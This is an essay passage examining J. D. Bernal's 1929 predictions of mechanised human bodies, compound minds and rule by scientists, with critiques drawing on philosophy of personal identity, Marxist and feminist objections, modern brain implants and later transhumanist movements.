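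By the end of 1928 the story had reached the British press. *Head Kept "Alive"* (1928), which New Zealand's Evening Star took from Britain's Sunday Chronicle, reports that one head lived for three hours. It opened and closed its eyes, turned when someone called and swallowed food. Bernal could have read such reports before finishing his book, but he would have had little time, since the Daily Herald was writing about the book by February 1929. He may have heard of the work earlier from other scientists. Another possible source is the work of the Belgian physiologist Corneille Heymans, who in the 1920s kept dogs' heads alive on blood from a second dog.

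Either way, "three-quarters" was too high. The dog's eyes, ears and tongue were still connected to its brain by their own nerves, and Bernal's physiologist would have to replace nearly all of these connections with artificial ones. Bernal also hoped that a brain could live for 300 years, almost 900,000 times as long as the dog's three hours. Salon quotes George Bernard Shaw's joke that he was tempted to have his own head cut off so that he could go on dictating plays. A head kept alive in this way would probably have struggled to dictate, since the dog in Moscow made no sound when it went through the motions of barking.

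Later experimenters did not get much nearer to what Bernal imagined. The American neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted dogs' brains in 1965 and a monkey's head in 1970, but nobody could rejoin the spinal cord. No human studies followed the dog transplant, according to Science News' *1960s dog brain transplant was not followed by human studies*. Bryukhonenko's machine had more success with whole bodies. According to *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, he stopped a dog's heart in 1926 and kept its blood circulating for two hours, and a colleague then used the device for experimental operations on heart valves. Bernal wanted to leave the heart behind, but surgeons now use descendants of such machines every day to repair it.

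### Larva, chrysalis, cylinder

In Bernal's scheme, a person would start life by ectogenesis, then spend 60 to 120 years in what he calls a larval stage, with plenty of time for "dancing, poetry and love-making". The person would leave the body only when it had no more to offer.

The next stage is like a chrysalis, and Bernal admits it would be unpleasant. Surgeons rebuild the organs and attach new senses and limbs, which the patient then has to learn to use. The patient can go on changing afterwards, because spare nerve connections allow new parts to be plugged in as needed. Bernal leaves open whether everyone would go through this, and that question leads to his idea of a divided humanity.

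Bernal's finished person is a short, rigid cylinder containing a brain, which floats in fluid at a constant temperature. An artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside the case supply the blood. The eyes look into an optical box connected to periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television, and the ears are connected to microphones and radio. Chemical tests replace smell and taste. The arms resemble a crab's and range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and some of them repair the others. The person seldom needs to go anywhere, because they can use sense organs and tools far away, and several people can take turns with the same ones.

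Bernal knew the new man would seem "strange, monstrous and inhuman", and says he felt distaste himself when he imagined the changes. He also considers a good practical objection, that people could get the same powers from instruments outside an ordinary body. He replies that life in even a clumsy cylinder is better than death, and that sooner or later the body's limits will hold people back. The first reply is sound for the dying physiologist but gives a healthy person no reason to volunteer. The second depends on how good external instruments become, and they have improved much faster than surgery. For example, an astronomer can already see in X-rays by looking at a screen.

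A more basic objection is that a brain may need a body to have a mind much like its original one. In *The Man of the Future*, a notice of the book in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News in December 1929, the reviewer complained that Bernal had failed to distinguish brain from personality, but thought he was sometimes aware of the problem. Bernal did recognise it, and wrote that the mind had always evolved in the company of a body and that the connections between them "must exceed our imagination". Fear, for instance, involves a racing heart and a rush of hormones, and the brain responds to both.

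*Brain in a Vat*, a reading list for the philosophy podcast Overthink, includes Bernal alongside Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who argue that anything able to keep a brain having normal experiences would have to perform so many of a body's functions that it would effectively be a body. If they are right, Bernal's cylinder could still succeed, but only as a new body with its own moods. Bernal partly anticipates this, since he thinks mechanised humans would control their feelings consciously and choose whichever suited the task. He considers such control too dangerous for people as they are, because most would choose to be ecstatic all the time, but he trusts their successors to have learned that happiness is not the purpose of life.

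### The compound mind

Bernal reasons that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect it through that device to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. At first people would use the link to exchange thoughts while they worked together. Then they would leave it connected for longer, until two or more brains "functioned as dual or multiple organisms". Each brain would keep some individuality because its cells would still be more densely connected to each other than to those in other brains.

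Bernal expects a compound mind to overcome isolation and death. Its members could share feelings and memories. A single brain in a cylinder would last for 300 or perhaps 1,000 years, but a compound mind could replace its members as they died. They would already have passed almost all their memories to "the common stock", so the self would continue. Bogdanov had promised something similar on a smaller scale, that sharing blood would enlarge people without dissolving them.

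The members of a compound mind would not be equals. Some might specialise in receiving sensations, and others in "ensuring the proper functioning of the others". Bernal calls this a hierarchy, and doesn't say whether anyone may leave it. Haldane's colonists on Venus could not shut out the voice of their community. Bernal's members might find it even harder to withdraw, because others would still have their memories.

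Bernal then imagines people learning to make living material, which they control as a tool and gradually substitute for parts of the brain. The brain spreads out over a large space, and every part of it can be repaired. Eventually none of the original tissue is left, and the new life "conserves none of the substance and all the spirit of the old". In the end, humanity may become masses of atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps finally turn into light.

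He presents this as the limit of what he can see, and the last step is hard to take literally. Thinking requires one signal to change another, but beams of light pass through each other with almost no effect, so a mind made only of light would have no means of thinking. The scattered atoms are a little more promising, though very slow, since a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. Bernal might not have seen this as a problem, because he expected such minds to perceive geological ages as movement.

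### Ruth and her replacement cells

Bernal asserts that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". This is very plausible for one cell, since people lose brain cells without noticing, but he needs it to hold for the replacement of all of them.

Suppose that surgeons replace every neuron in a patient called Ruth with a small device over thirty years, at about 90 a second. Each device receives and sends the same signals as the cell it replaced. Ruth feels no different after the first day. No later day seems more dangerous than the first, so Bernal would conclude that she is still conscious at the end.

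But small changes could add up, and Ruth's experience might fade a little every year until nothing was left, while the devices went on producing everything she would have said. The philosopher John Searle thought this possible, and imagined a patient who loses his visual experience but hears his own voice describe what is in front of him. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that Ruth would then be badly mistaken about her own experience halfway through the replacement, while reasoning perfectly well about everything else. He found that hard to believe and concluded that her experience would not fade. His argument is good, but it rests on what seems believable, and nobody could test it by asking Ruth, because she would give the same answers either way.

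Chalmers's argument also covers only devices that do exactly what the cells did, and Bernal wanted better ones. If Ruth's new cells remember more and tire less, she will begin to think and want things that the old Ruth would not have. She may still be the same person, since a woman of 80 differs greatly from the child she was. But Bernal would then have to say how much change she can survive, and he never does.

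Suppose the surgeons kept Ruth's old cells alive and reassembled them in a second cylinder. Thomas Hobbes described the same puzzle in the seventeenth century, with a ship whose old planks someone saves and reassembles. Two women would remember Ruth's childhood and want her house. They cannot both be Ruth, for the same reason that two copies of Fedorov's serf could not both be the serf. The first has the unbroken history, and the second has the original cells. Most people would say the first was Ruth if the second had never existed, but it is odd for her survival to depend on whether someone in another room threw the old cells away.

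Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to defend the reply mentioned earlier in the serf's case, that exact identity is not what matters in survival. This helps Bernal, who claimed only that consciousness would continue. Ruth could have what she reasonably wants from survival even if there were no fact about which woman was Ruth.

### Peter and the other nine

The compound mind is a harder case. Suppose Peter is one of ten brains in it. He dies after 300 years, by which time the other nine can remember his seventh birthday as if they had been there. A new brain takes his place. After some centuries the other nine have also died and been replaced, but the memories and the work go on. Bernal is right that the compound mind has survived, but it has survived in the way an old college does after its founders have died.

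Popowich (2021), in *Compound Brain or General Intellect?*, attributes to Bernal the view, held by John Locke, that memory makes someone the same person over time. On that view, each of the nine who remember Peter's birthday would be Peter, and because they share those memories, they would also be one another. Popowich contrasts Locke with David Hume, who thought that memory only creates the illusion of a lasting self. If Hume is right, Peter has no lasting self that he could lose or the compound mind could preserve.

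Bernal's best reply would be that the ten brains were one person. Peter's death would then be like a small stroke, which kills part of a brain without killing anybody. But Bernal also says that each brain stays "chiefly occupied with its individual mental development", and the more this is true, the more Peter's death is an ordinary death. Bernal can't fully promise both that the members stay distinct and that nobody in particular dies when one brain does. He came near to admitting this later in the book, where he says that close communication between minds would impair "the very existence of the ego".

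Some evidence suggests that the closeness of the connection matters. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to things the other has not seen, although the patient behaves normally most of the time. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, but they are plainly two people with different tastes. Their case supports Bernal's belief that joined minds could stay individual. It gives less support to his idea of immortality, since we would not say that a twin who died would live on in her sister.

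Parfit offers Peter the more modest comfort that, if survival is a matter of degree, he survives to some extent, because others will carry on his projects and remember his life from the inside. In that case, Bernal's more careful statement that death would take on a "far less terrible aspect" is reasonable. His remark that members would feel more devoted to the whole than any religious fanatic is much weaker support for survival, since soldiers have died happily for a regiment without surviving in it.

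Popowich objects instead that Bernal treats people as complete individuals who exist before society and then choose to join together. He thinks a Marxist should start from the social relations that make people individuals at all. This criticism is only partly fair. Bernal does begin with separate brains, but their owners have lived among other people for up to 120 years, and nothing in his account requires them to have formed their characters alone. And although other people helped to make Peter who he is, a social theory of the self would not answer his question of whether he will wake up tomorrow.

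### What implants can do

Surgeons have now taken Bernal's "decisive step" in a small way. *The Merge* (Vance) describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink, who moves a computer cursor by thought. Flexible threads in the brain pick up the activity of nerve cells, and software works out the intended movement. In November 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reported that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the kind companies run before asking to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then. One of them, Bradford Smith, who has the paralysing disease ALS, types with his implant. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) describes another trial, in which a patient's imagined words came out in the voice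 the patient had before the illness. Michigan Medicine is testing a rival implant made by Paradromics.

Artificial senses now exist too. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that Science Corp is now allowed to sell its eye implant in Europe. A camera in a pair of glasses sends the scene in infrared light to a chip under the retina, and the chip stimulates the cells that still work. Bernal wanted eyes that could see infrared, but wearers use this implant to see ordinary things such as letters. The engineer Kevin Warwick came closer to Bernal's idea when he connected an ultrasonic detector to a nerve in his arm. He told *Griffith Review* that he could sense the world "like a bat".

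Almost all these patients are trying to recover something that illness or injury took from them. William Muirhead, the neurosurgeon who leads the British trial, says in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* that it aims to restore autonomy to people with severe paralysis. They keep their bodies, and most would be delighted to use their hands again. The connection Bernal imagined between nerve and machine, which would last for centuries, is also a long way off. Many of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers had to rewrite the software to compensate.

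The compound mind is further away still. In 2002 Warwick and his wife Irena each had electrodes in an arm, and when one of them moved a hand the other felt a pulse. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington described a game in which two people watched a falling block and sent a simple signal telling a third person whether to turn it. The third person, who could not see where the block had to land, got it right about 81 per cent of the time. The equipment was caps and magnets on the outside of the head. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Even if two people each had an implant and every electrode worked in both directions, there would be only about one connection between their brains for every 200,000 between the two halves of Peter's.

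## Dividing humanity in two: Bernal on rule by scientists

Bernal thought most people would hate even the milder changes to the body, let alone a mechanical one, and that humanity might therefore split into two kinds, one altered and one not. He called this dimorphism, the biological term for a species having two distinct forms, such as peacocks and peahens. He introduced the idea at the end of "The Devil", his chapter on people's own fears and confusions, and developed it in the last chapter, "Possibility".

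### Why ability is not enough

Bernal argued that human development could stop if people lost either the ability to think creatively or the desire to do so. He thought they could cope with the threats to ability. Specialists were losing touch with each other's work, but he believed a better system for distributing knowledge would fix that. Scientists had so far worked alone or in small groups, like hunters in rich country. He expected that they would soon need planned projects with hundreds of workers and might lose their originality as a result, so he wanted even routine workers to have enough education to suggest changes. He was right that projects would grow this large. A 2015 paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass listed more than 5,000 authors.

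Bernal worried more about desire. Freud had taught his generation to see art and science as substitutes for more primitive satisfactions. If that was true, a better psychology might give people those satisfactions directly, and nobody would have a motive for research. Humanity might then settle permanently into "an idyllic, Melanesian existence" of eating, friendship, love-making, dancing and singing.

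The real Melanesians were busier than this. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who had lived in the Trobriand Islands, reported in 1922 that the islanders grew perhaps twice as much food as they could eat and made long, dangerous voyages to exchange shell ornaments. Evidently, people who have enough do not always stop striving. Bernal hoped for something similar. He thought psychology might free people from the inner conflicts that hinder thought, so that they could live "more fully human and fully intellectual lives". Charles Darwin is some evidence that this is possible, since he was rich and happily married but still worked for decades.

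Bernal treats contentment as a danger without saying whom it would harm. If everyone were well fed, friendly and singing, people would miss out on discoveries, but only someone who already valued discovery would regret that. He answers in the chapter "Synthesis" that daring and experiment are "the essential quality of life", even though they will always put humanity and its successors at risk of destroying themselves. This is a preference, as he half admits when he writes that each person must follow their own desires and accept that an opponent "may be as right as himself".

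He also expected active resistance, because the faster conditions change, the less people can adapt and the more violently they react. But change also gives power to those who bring it about, and so far "the mechanists have always been the victors". He thought a severe crisis, most likely caused by society's failure to adjust to its machines, could reverse this. Dimorphism would let the "humanizers" and the "mechanizers" develop separately instead of fighting until one side won.

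### From advisers to rulers

In "Possibility", Bernal wrote that human societies had so far been arrangements for producing food and comfort, and he believed they would eventually succeed. People would then need another reason to keep living, and a few might "live to think instead of thinking to live". He doubted that everyone would, just as most fish stayed in the sea when some moved onto land.

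Bernal saw a difficulty with this comparison. Humanity had become virtually a single society, and he knew of no case in which a new type had developed inside one. But a society could produce another society within itself, which then grew apart. Earlier aristocracies had not separated in this way because they differed only superficially from other people and were not advancing, so others overthrew them or caught up. Scientists might be an exception because their knowledge kept growing.

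Bernal expected the separation to start quietly, with scientists advising governments. As psychology improved, advice would become more powerful and force less so, until "real sovereignty" lay with the advisory bodies. Their members would keep the world running as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and spend the rest of their time on research. Most people, healthy and prosperous, would gladly let them run it. New discoveries in psychology and physiology would help the rulers maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

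Next, some of the experts would alter their bodies or move into space, and a physical barrier would replace the earlier difference of interests. Bernal guessed that the experts and those who thought like them would make up about ten per cent of the world's population, or some 200 million people in 1929. He thought their departure would cause less conflict than trying to change everybody. The majority would tolerate these "fanatical but useful people", and by the time it noticed that something terrifying had happened, it could do nothing.

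It is doubtful that scientists who advise a government would come to rule it, because advisers have power only while somebody listens. In 1949 a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Advisers give reasons, which their listeners can reject. On Bogdanov's Mars, for example, the statisticians report a shortage and workers decide whether to respond. Bernal's remark about docility describes a different kind of power, in which rulers can manage what people want and so have no need to give reasons.

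Bernal agreed with Russell that the existing rulers might try to run such a state, but expected them to become inefficient and be overthrown by the clever people they had excluded. He thought even scientists would become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy" unless they kept increasing their power over nature. This argument is about how long the regime would last, and it implies, unpleasantly, that a government that recruited every clever malcontent would be very stable, because the majority would have nobody left to lead a revolt.

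### What holds people together

Bernal then argues that scientists' dependence on everyone else stands in the way of a split. Laboratories were coming to resemble factories, with growing numbers of routine workers, and mechanised bodies and colonies in space would need far more outside help. Science also needs first-class minds, and until someone can recognise a future genius in "an infant or an ovum", finding them requires educating everybody.

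His point about recruits is sound, because a scientific caste that recruited only its own children would soon be short of talent. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that able people have children with each other, and that children inherit half of their parents' advantage. If the most able tenth left, about two-thirds of the most able tenth of the next generation would still come from the families who stayed.

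But recruiting from everyone may not prevent dimorphism. Bernal's mechanised people start life with ordinary bodies and change them later, so they could recruit from the unaltered population indefinitely. The medieval Catholic clergy was officially celibate and drew its members from lay families, yet it remained a separate and powerful order for centuries. Bernal would reply that recruits bring their loyalties with them. He thought scientists' attachment to other people was probably the strongest obstacle to dimorphism. They resembled their neighbours in everything but their work, and the suggestion that they were founding a new species would shock them. He wrote that they believe they are serving humanity "whether they are inventing submarines or depth charges". But that belief may do little to protect anyone, since submarines had drowned thousands of people in the First World War.

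He expected both obstacles to weaken. As scientists became more important, they would control large funds, and their institutions might become almost independent states that ran experiments outsiders could not judge. Scientists might end up in positions they would never have chosen, because "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity".

### A ruling species in a classless society

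Bernal thought capitalists would never let a scientific corporation grow that powerful, so a proletarian dictatorship would probably have to come first. In a Soviet state that no longer feared capitalist attack, he expected power to pass gradually to the scientific institutions, until they governed the country. He called this "a further stage of the Marxian hierarchy of domination". In Marx's sequence of ruling classes, capitalists displaced feudal lords and workers would displace capitalists. Bernal added scientists after the workers. Education would teach everyone else to value science above morality or politics, so they would be less likely to resist.

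Marx expected the workers to be the last class to take power, because they would abolish classes altogether. In 1875 he wrote that the opposition between mental and physical labour would disappear in a developed communist society, but Bernal's scheme would make it permanent by building it into people's bodies. Marx's anarchist opponent Mikhail Bakunin had warned in 1872 that Marx's socialism would lead to the rule of scientific intelligence, which he considered the most aristocratic and arrogant form of government. Bernal predicted nearly the same thing but was far less alarmed by it.

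Bakunin had also argued that workers who governed would cease to be workers. Marx answered in his notes that a factory owner does not cease to be a capitalist when he joins the town council. That reply is fair for offices people can leave. A councillor still lives an ordinary life and may lose the next election, but one of Bernal's rulers would have given up an ordinary body and could not easily return to ordinary life.

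Whether a classless society could produce a ruling species depends partly on what "class" means. If a class is a group that owns the means of production, Bernal's scientists would not be one, since they own nothing. But they would control the machinery that feeds everyone, and a Marxist should care more about control than about legal title. Engels had predicted that the administration of things would replace the government of people. Bernal's experts would still be governing people, because they would keep the population docile, even if they claimed only to administer things.

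The unaltered majority might even be worse off than workers under capitalism. Marx's workers have power because their employers need their labour and they can withhold it. Once machines do the work and the altered live in space, a strike on Earth would harm only the strikers. A society could include altered people without being ruled by them if everyone else could understand and control the machinery and dismiss those who ran it, but Bernal's majority has given all this up before the division begins.

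### Smaller numbers or a zoo

Bernal considers whether the two kinds could live together. The scientists could be seen as leaving humanity behind, or "the humanity that counts" could be seen as changing as a whole and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn" to join it. If the world had no room for both kinds, the better organised would be "obliged in self-defence to reduce the numbers of the others", until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them.

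Bernal does not say how they would do it. They might limit births or kill people, though he describes it as "the old mechanism of extinction". Either way, "self-defence" is the wrong term, because the danger he names is inconvenience. When Sterni proposes exterminating the people of Earth in *Red Star*, he at least predicts that they would fight.

Bernal wrote that colonies in space offered "a very convenient solution". The old humanity would keep the Earth and be regarded with "a curious reverence" by the people in the colonies. The planet might become "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants did not know they were there for observation and experiment. This should please both sides, he wrote, since the scientists would get their knowledge and the humanists their good life on Earth.

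The humanists would have reason to complain if they found out. From 1932 to 1972 the United States Public Health Service observed hundreds of black men with syphilis in Alabama, told them it was treating them for "bad blood", and withheld effective treatment. The men's ignorance made the study possible and was part of the wrong. The scientists running Bernal's zoo might treat the humanists much more kindly, but the humanists still could not refuse an experiment. They also would not be in what Bernal calls "undisputed possession" of the planet if someone else was managing it.

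Bernal gave his scheme as a whole an even chance, with no separate odds for dimorphism, the reduction of unaltered humans or the human zoo. He was fairly cautious about dimorphism, calling it "not necessarily the most improbable" outcome and saying that the balance was then against it.

### Forecast, recommendation or provocation

There is good evidence that Bernal meant all this as a forecast. He opens the book by warning that desire misleads prophets, and he describes the forces against a split as carefully as those for it. He also says that fear of an immediate split is unfounded, which someone campaigning for a split would hardly stress.

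Bernal's vocabulary is less neutral. He calls the two possible parts of humanity "progressive" and "unprogressive", and describes a popular movement against science as "primitive obscurantism". He predicts that "very sane reactionaries" in every age will urge people to stay as they are, and that events will carry these reactionaries along anyway. The phrase "the humanity that counts" is harder to judge, because he presents it as one of two points of view, though he doesn't object to it.

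The zoo looks like a provocation. Bernal recommends it to both sides in a serious tone and then says that "somehow it fails", because people do not really want a probable future and keep hoping for a miracle. He had admitted to feeling some of the distaste he expected in his readers. He ends the book by asking whether people will turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires, or whether recognising their new powers will change those desires "into the service of the future".

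That question indicates where Bernal stood. Although he was mainly forecasting, he sympathised with the mechanisers and hoped that readers who saw the future clearly would come to want it. But a forecast can't show that anyone ought to change their desires to suit it. If people expect a tyranny, they have a reason to prevent it, and learning to like it would only make it more likely.

### Objections from the left

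Feminists and Marxists have both criticised Bernal's faith in the scientist. Rose and Rose write that his universalism, the belief that science served all humanity, had served men more than women and white people more than black people. They connect the disembodied intelligences he imagined in the future with his archive, which kept his science and politics but left out most of his private life. He believed in sexual freedom for both sexes, but they report that his affairs often hurt the women more than him. They also credit him with making his laboratory a refuge for women scientists, including Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray pictures had helped to reveal the structure of DNA.

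Their description of his future is a little unfair, since his people live a full life in ordinary bodies before they leave them. But their larger complaint finds support in "Possibility", where Bernal writes that "devotion to children has never been the mainspring of human activity". In 1929 most women spent much of their adult lives raising children, so he could only have believed this if he was thinking mainly of men. His ruling tenth would also have been largely male if it had formed then, since the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, elected its first women only in 1945.

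Gary Werskey, a historian who interviewed several of the left-wing scientists of the 1930s, was more concerned with their politics. In a 1975 article that Rose and Rose quote, he argued that the Communist Party encouraged its intellectuals to organise separately from other members, which left party officials in full control. He called this a rationale for "a privileged elite within the vanguard". Werskey was writing about the party, not Bernal's 1929 book, but both involve experts who separate from the people they are supposed to serve. Rose and Rose reject his picture of Bernal as the party's tool for winning over intellectuals, noting that Bernal also joined street protests and trade-union work. This is a better answer to the charge about his motives than to the one about elites, because someone can march with workers and still expect experts to plan for them.

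### "Science is communism"

Bernal's views changed after the Depression and the 1931 congress in London. He no longer trusted capitalism to provide plenty, since he saw trained people out of work while others went hungry. According to Tribune, he helped form the Social Relations of Science movement, an informal network that wanted scientists to take part in public affairs. He opened his best-known book, *The Social Function of Science* (1939), by writing that the war and then the economic crisis had shaken people's belief that science would steadily improve their lives (quoted in Tyabji, *Science or Society*, 1999).

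In "The Social Function of Science", an essay published shortly before his book of the same name, Bernal (1938) predicted that science would cease to belong to "a selected few" and become "the common heritage of mankind". This is almost the reverse of dimorphism. He now measured science by whether it ended starvation, disease, slavery and war, and said nobody need do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day. "In its endeavour, science is communism," he wrote, because scientists collaborate willingly and build on each other's results. Among them, "not orders, but advice, determine action". In his 1929 account, scientists came to rule by advising everybody else, but here they advised one another, and he offered their cooperation as a model for the whole of society.

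The book also made practical proposals. Rose and Rose report that Bernal wanted Britain to spend 1 per cent of its national product on science, ten times what he had estimated in 1936. He wanted a council of all the scientific staff, including technicians, to run each laboratory, and assistants to be able to rise through the ranks. These measures would strengthen the ties between scientists and the people who work with them, which in 1929 he had expected to weaken.

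Some of the older view survived. *In Retrospect* (Pielke, 2014) quotes Bernal's claim that the scientist sees politics as "a problem to which a solution must first be found and then applied", and suggests that it now seems naive. The claim assumes people already agree on what counts as a solution. In the 1938 essay, Bernal also made it science's task to find out which personal and social desires were real and which were "fantastic". Scientists can show people that a wish is impossible or would have effects they dislike. But a committee with authority to declare other people's desires unreal would have much of the power he had given the ruling scientists nine years earlier.

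The Oxford biologist John Baker attacked the book in a "Counterblast to Bernalism", and joked that Bernal would soon forbid him to stain his specimens with gentian violet. According to Rose and Rose, Bernal answered that planning was meant to create the conditions for free thought at the laboratory bench. But when the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of Lysenko, Bernal sided with Lysenko, partly because the West was using the affair against the Soviet Union. In 1953 Bernal praised Stalin as "a great scientist". Sheehan, who defends Bernal's Marxism, thinks he should have been more critical and could have helped to end Lysenko's influence sooner.

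The affair also counts against Bernal's 1929 forecast. Soviet scientific institutions did not become the government, and the government told them what to believe about heredity. Bernal could say that his forecast required the country to be safe from capitalist attack, and that it never had been. Many later Communist leaders had technical training. In 2002 all nine members of the Chinese party's highest committee were engineers by education, but they had risen through the party rather than through laboratories.

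Werskey told Ienna (2023), in *A Radical Trajectory in Science Studies*, that Harold Wilson's Labour government of the 1960s had absorbed "Bernalism" as a world-view. Rose and Rose (1979), in *Radical Science and its Enemies*, complain that much of the 1930s movement dissolved into "techno-economism", the belief that more and better-managed research will by itself make a country prosper. Some of Bernal's former allies became government advisers, but his Communism kept him out of most such posts. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also removed him from its council after he attacked Western science in a speech in Moscow.

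Bernal's stated politics became more democratic. In *Marx and Science* (1952), which Rose and Rose consider his best statement of these ideas, he wanted most scientists to come from the working people, and working people to join in research on their own problems. But he never disowned the earlier book. In its 1968 foreword, he wrote that he had "a great attachment" to it and that it held the seeds of much of his later thinking. He most wanted to alter the last chapters, which contain the ruling scientists and the zoo, but he didn't say what he would replace them with.

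## What later transhumanists took from these writers, and what critics infer

People had been borrowing from Bernal's book for more than thirty years when he wrote his 1968 foreword. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, writers mined it for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant of this small work". Those who had never heard of it may have picked up its ideas second-hand or thought of them independently. Anyone who thinks for long about improving people will probably come up with longer lives and better brains, so a resemblance is weak evidence of influence, much weaker than an acknowledged debt.

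### Bernal's readers

In the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), a novel that covers the whole history of the universe, the English philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote that Bernal's "fascinating little book" had suggested certain ideas about artificial planets. He did not credit Bernal with the novel's communal minds, in which the inhabitants of a whole world think as one. Stapledon's earlier novel *Last and First Men* (1930) probably owes something to Haldane, although the only evidence is its plot. The moon starts to fall towards the Earth, and humans move to Venus and exterminate the natives, much as they do in Haldane's "The Last Judgment".

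Arthur C. Clarke said that no book had influenced his life more than Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, and he called Bernal's book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". At the end of Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), the children of Earth merge into a single mind and leave their bodies behind. He could have taken this idea from either writer.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that captured nearly all the light. He said he had taken the idea from Stapledon. Bernal had already expected people to turn stars into heat engines, so he may have influenced Dyson indirectly. The connection was explicit by 1972, when Dyson named a lecture after Bernal's book and gave it at Birkbeck, the London college where Bernal had taught. Dyson's proposal in the lecture to grow genetically altered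 trees on comets was his own idea.

The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* extends the line of influence to computing. Drawing on a history by Dyson's son George, it reports that Stapledon's interest in hive minds led the mathematician I. J. Good to think about networks of computers. It also influenced Paul Baran, whose theory of distributed networks helped lead to the internet. Nobody has shown that Bernal's idea of a compound mind passed to Good through Stapledon, because Stapledon thanked Bernal for artificial planets, while Good was interested in hive minds.

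### Huxley's word and Bostrom's history

Haldane and Julian Huxley co-wrote a textbook, *Animal Biology* (1927), and both signed the geneticists' manifesto of 1939. In 1936 Huxley had told the Eugenics Society that nobody could fairly compare people's inborn abilities until their living conditions were more equal, which was close to Muller's argument. Haldane and Huxley were friends and plainly knew each other's views, but it is harder to show that Huxley got his transhumanism from Haldane, because Huxley had been writing about evolution as a kind of progress since before the First World War.

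In his 1957 essay, Huxley wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He described this as "man remaining man", but he also expected human life to become as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a much earlier human with a smaller brain. These statements are hard to reconcile, so a reader could take the essay either as a call for better education and wider experience or as a forecast of posthumans.

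In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Dunér traces Huxley's thinking from the interwar years to the 1970s and looks for continuity with later transhumanists. She studies a shared way of thinking, which is a reasonable subject for a historian but weaker evidence of influence than a letter or a footnote.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, claimed Haldane and Bernal as forerunners in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005). He wrote that *Daedalus* had set off a chain of discussions about the future, including Bernal's book and Stapledon's novels. This is fair, since Bernal wrote for the series that *Daedalus* had opened. But Bostrom's history begins with the Epic of Gilgamesh, as a precedent for the wish to live for ever, so a work's inclusion does not show that it led anyone to found the association. He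 also dated Huxley's passage on transhumanism to 1927, thirty years too early.

Organised transhumanism began in California in the late 1980s, so it was well established when Bostrom wrote. His history is evidence that transhumanists later valued Haldane and Bernal, but not that either man had much influence on the movement's founding. Clarke and other novelists probably did bring some of Bernal's ideas to its founders.

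### Two cosmisms

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. It opens with ten convictions, most of them written by the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco. According to these convictions, people will merge with technology, copy their minds into computers, spread to the stars, and eventually use science to achieve most of what religions promise.

Fedorov had hoped for much of this, but the best evidence of a connection is the name "cosmism". e-flux's *No Man's Space* describes Russian cosmism as a niche subject until the end of the 2000s, when transhumanists, including Goertzel, began to take an interest. They already believed in immortality and the settlement of space, so the Russians could give them a tradition but hardly their basic aims. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had already used "Cosmists" in another sense, for people who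 wanted to build godlike machines even if humanity might not survive them.

Goertzel's cosmism also changes what Fedorov considered most important, the duty to conquer death. In the manifesto this becomes a choice, and technology gives an indefinite lifespan to "those who choose to leave biology behind". Prisco comes closer to Fedorov, since he hopes future science will bring back the dead. But Prisco presents this mainly as a comforting possibility, while Fedorov expected everyone to work for it.

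### Bogdanov, Trotsky and a litre of plasma

No one seems to have found evidence that Bogdanov or Trotsky influenced the founders of organised transhumanism. *Literature and Revolution* was available in English from 1925, but *Red Star* was not until the 1980s. The work that most clearly draws on *Red Star* is Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Red Mars* (1992), which has a revolutionary called Arkady Bogdanov among its first settlers. Robinson was more interested in how to organise a new society than in how to remake the body.

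The American businessman Bryan Johnson's plasma transfusions resemble Bogdanov's blood exchanges but came from a different line of research. In 2023 Johnson, who was trying to slow his own ageing, received a litre of plasma from his 17-year-old son and gave a litre of his own to his 70-year-old father. The plasma passed only from younger to older, whereas Bogdanov's exchanges went both ways. Johnson soon stopped using his son's plasma because he could detect no benefit. The research behind such transfusions included a 2005 experiment in which scientists at Stanford joined the circulations of old and young mice and found that the old ones' muscles healed better. Physiologists had been joining animals in this way since the 1860s.

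### Who was supposed to benefit

Bogdanov, Trotsky and Haldane imagined whole societies improving themselves together. The Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, instead saw a better body as something a person might buy. Globaia's digest of their beliefs reports that they wanted free individuals and free markets to steer the future, without government involvement.

The contrast between the early writers and modern transhumanists has exceptions on both sides. Bernal expected only a minority to change. Bostrom has argued that everybody should have access to enhancement, and some transhumanists want governments to pay for it. The biggest difference is that modern transhumanists usually insist that nobody should have to change, while Trotsky, like the student in Haldane's *Daedalus*, never mentions a right to refuse.

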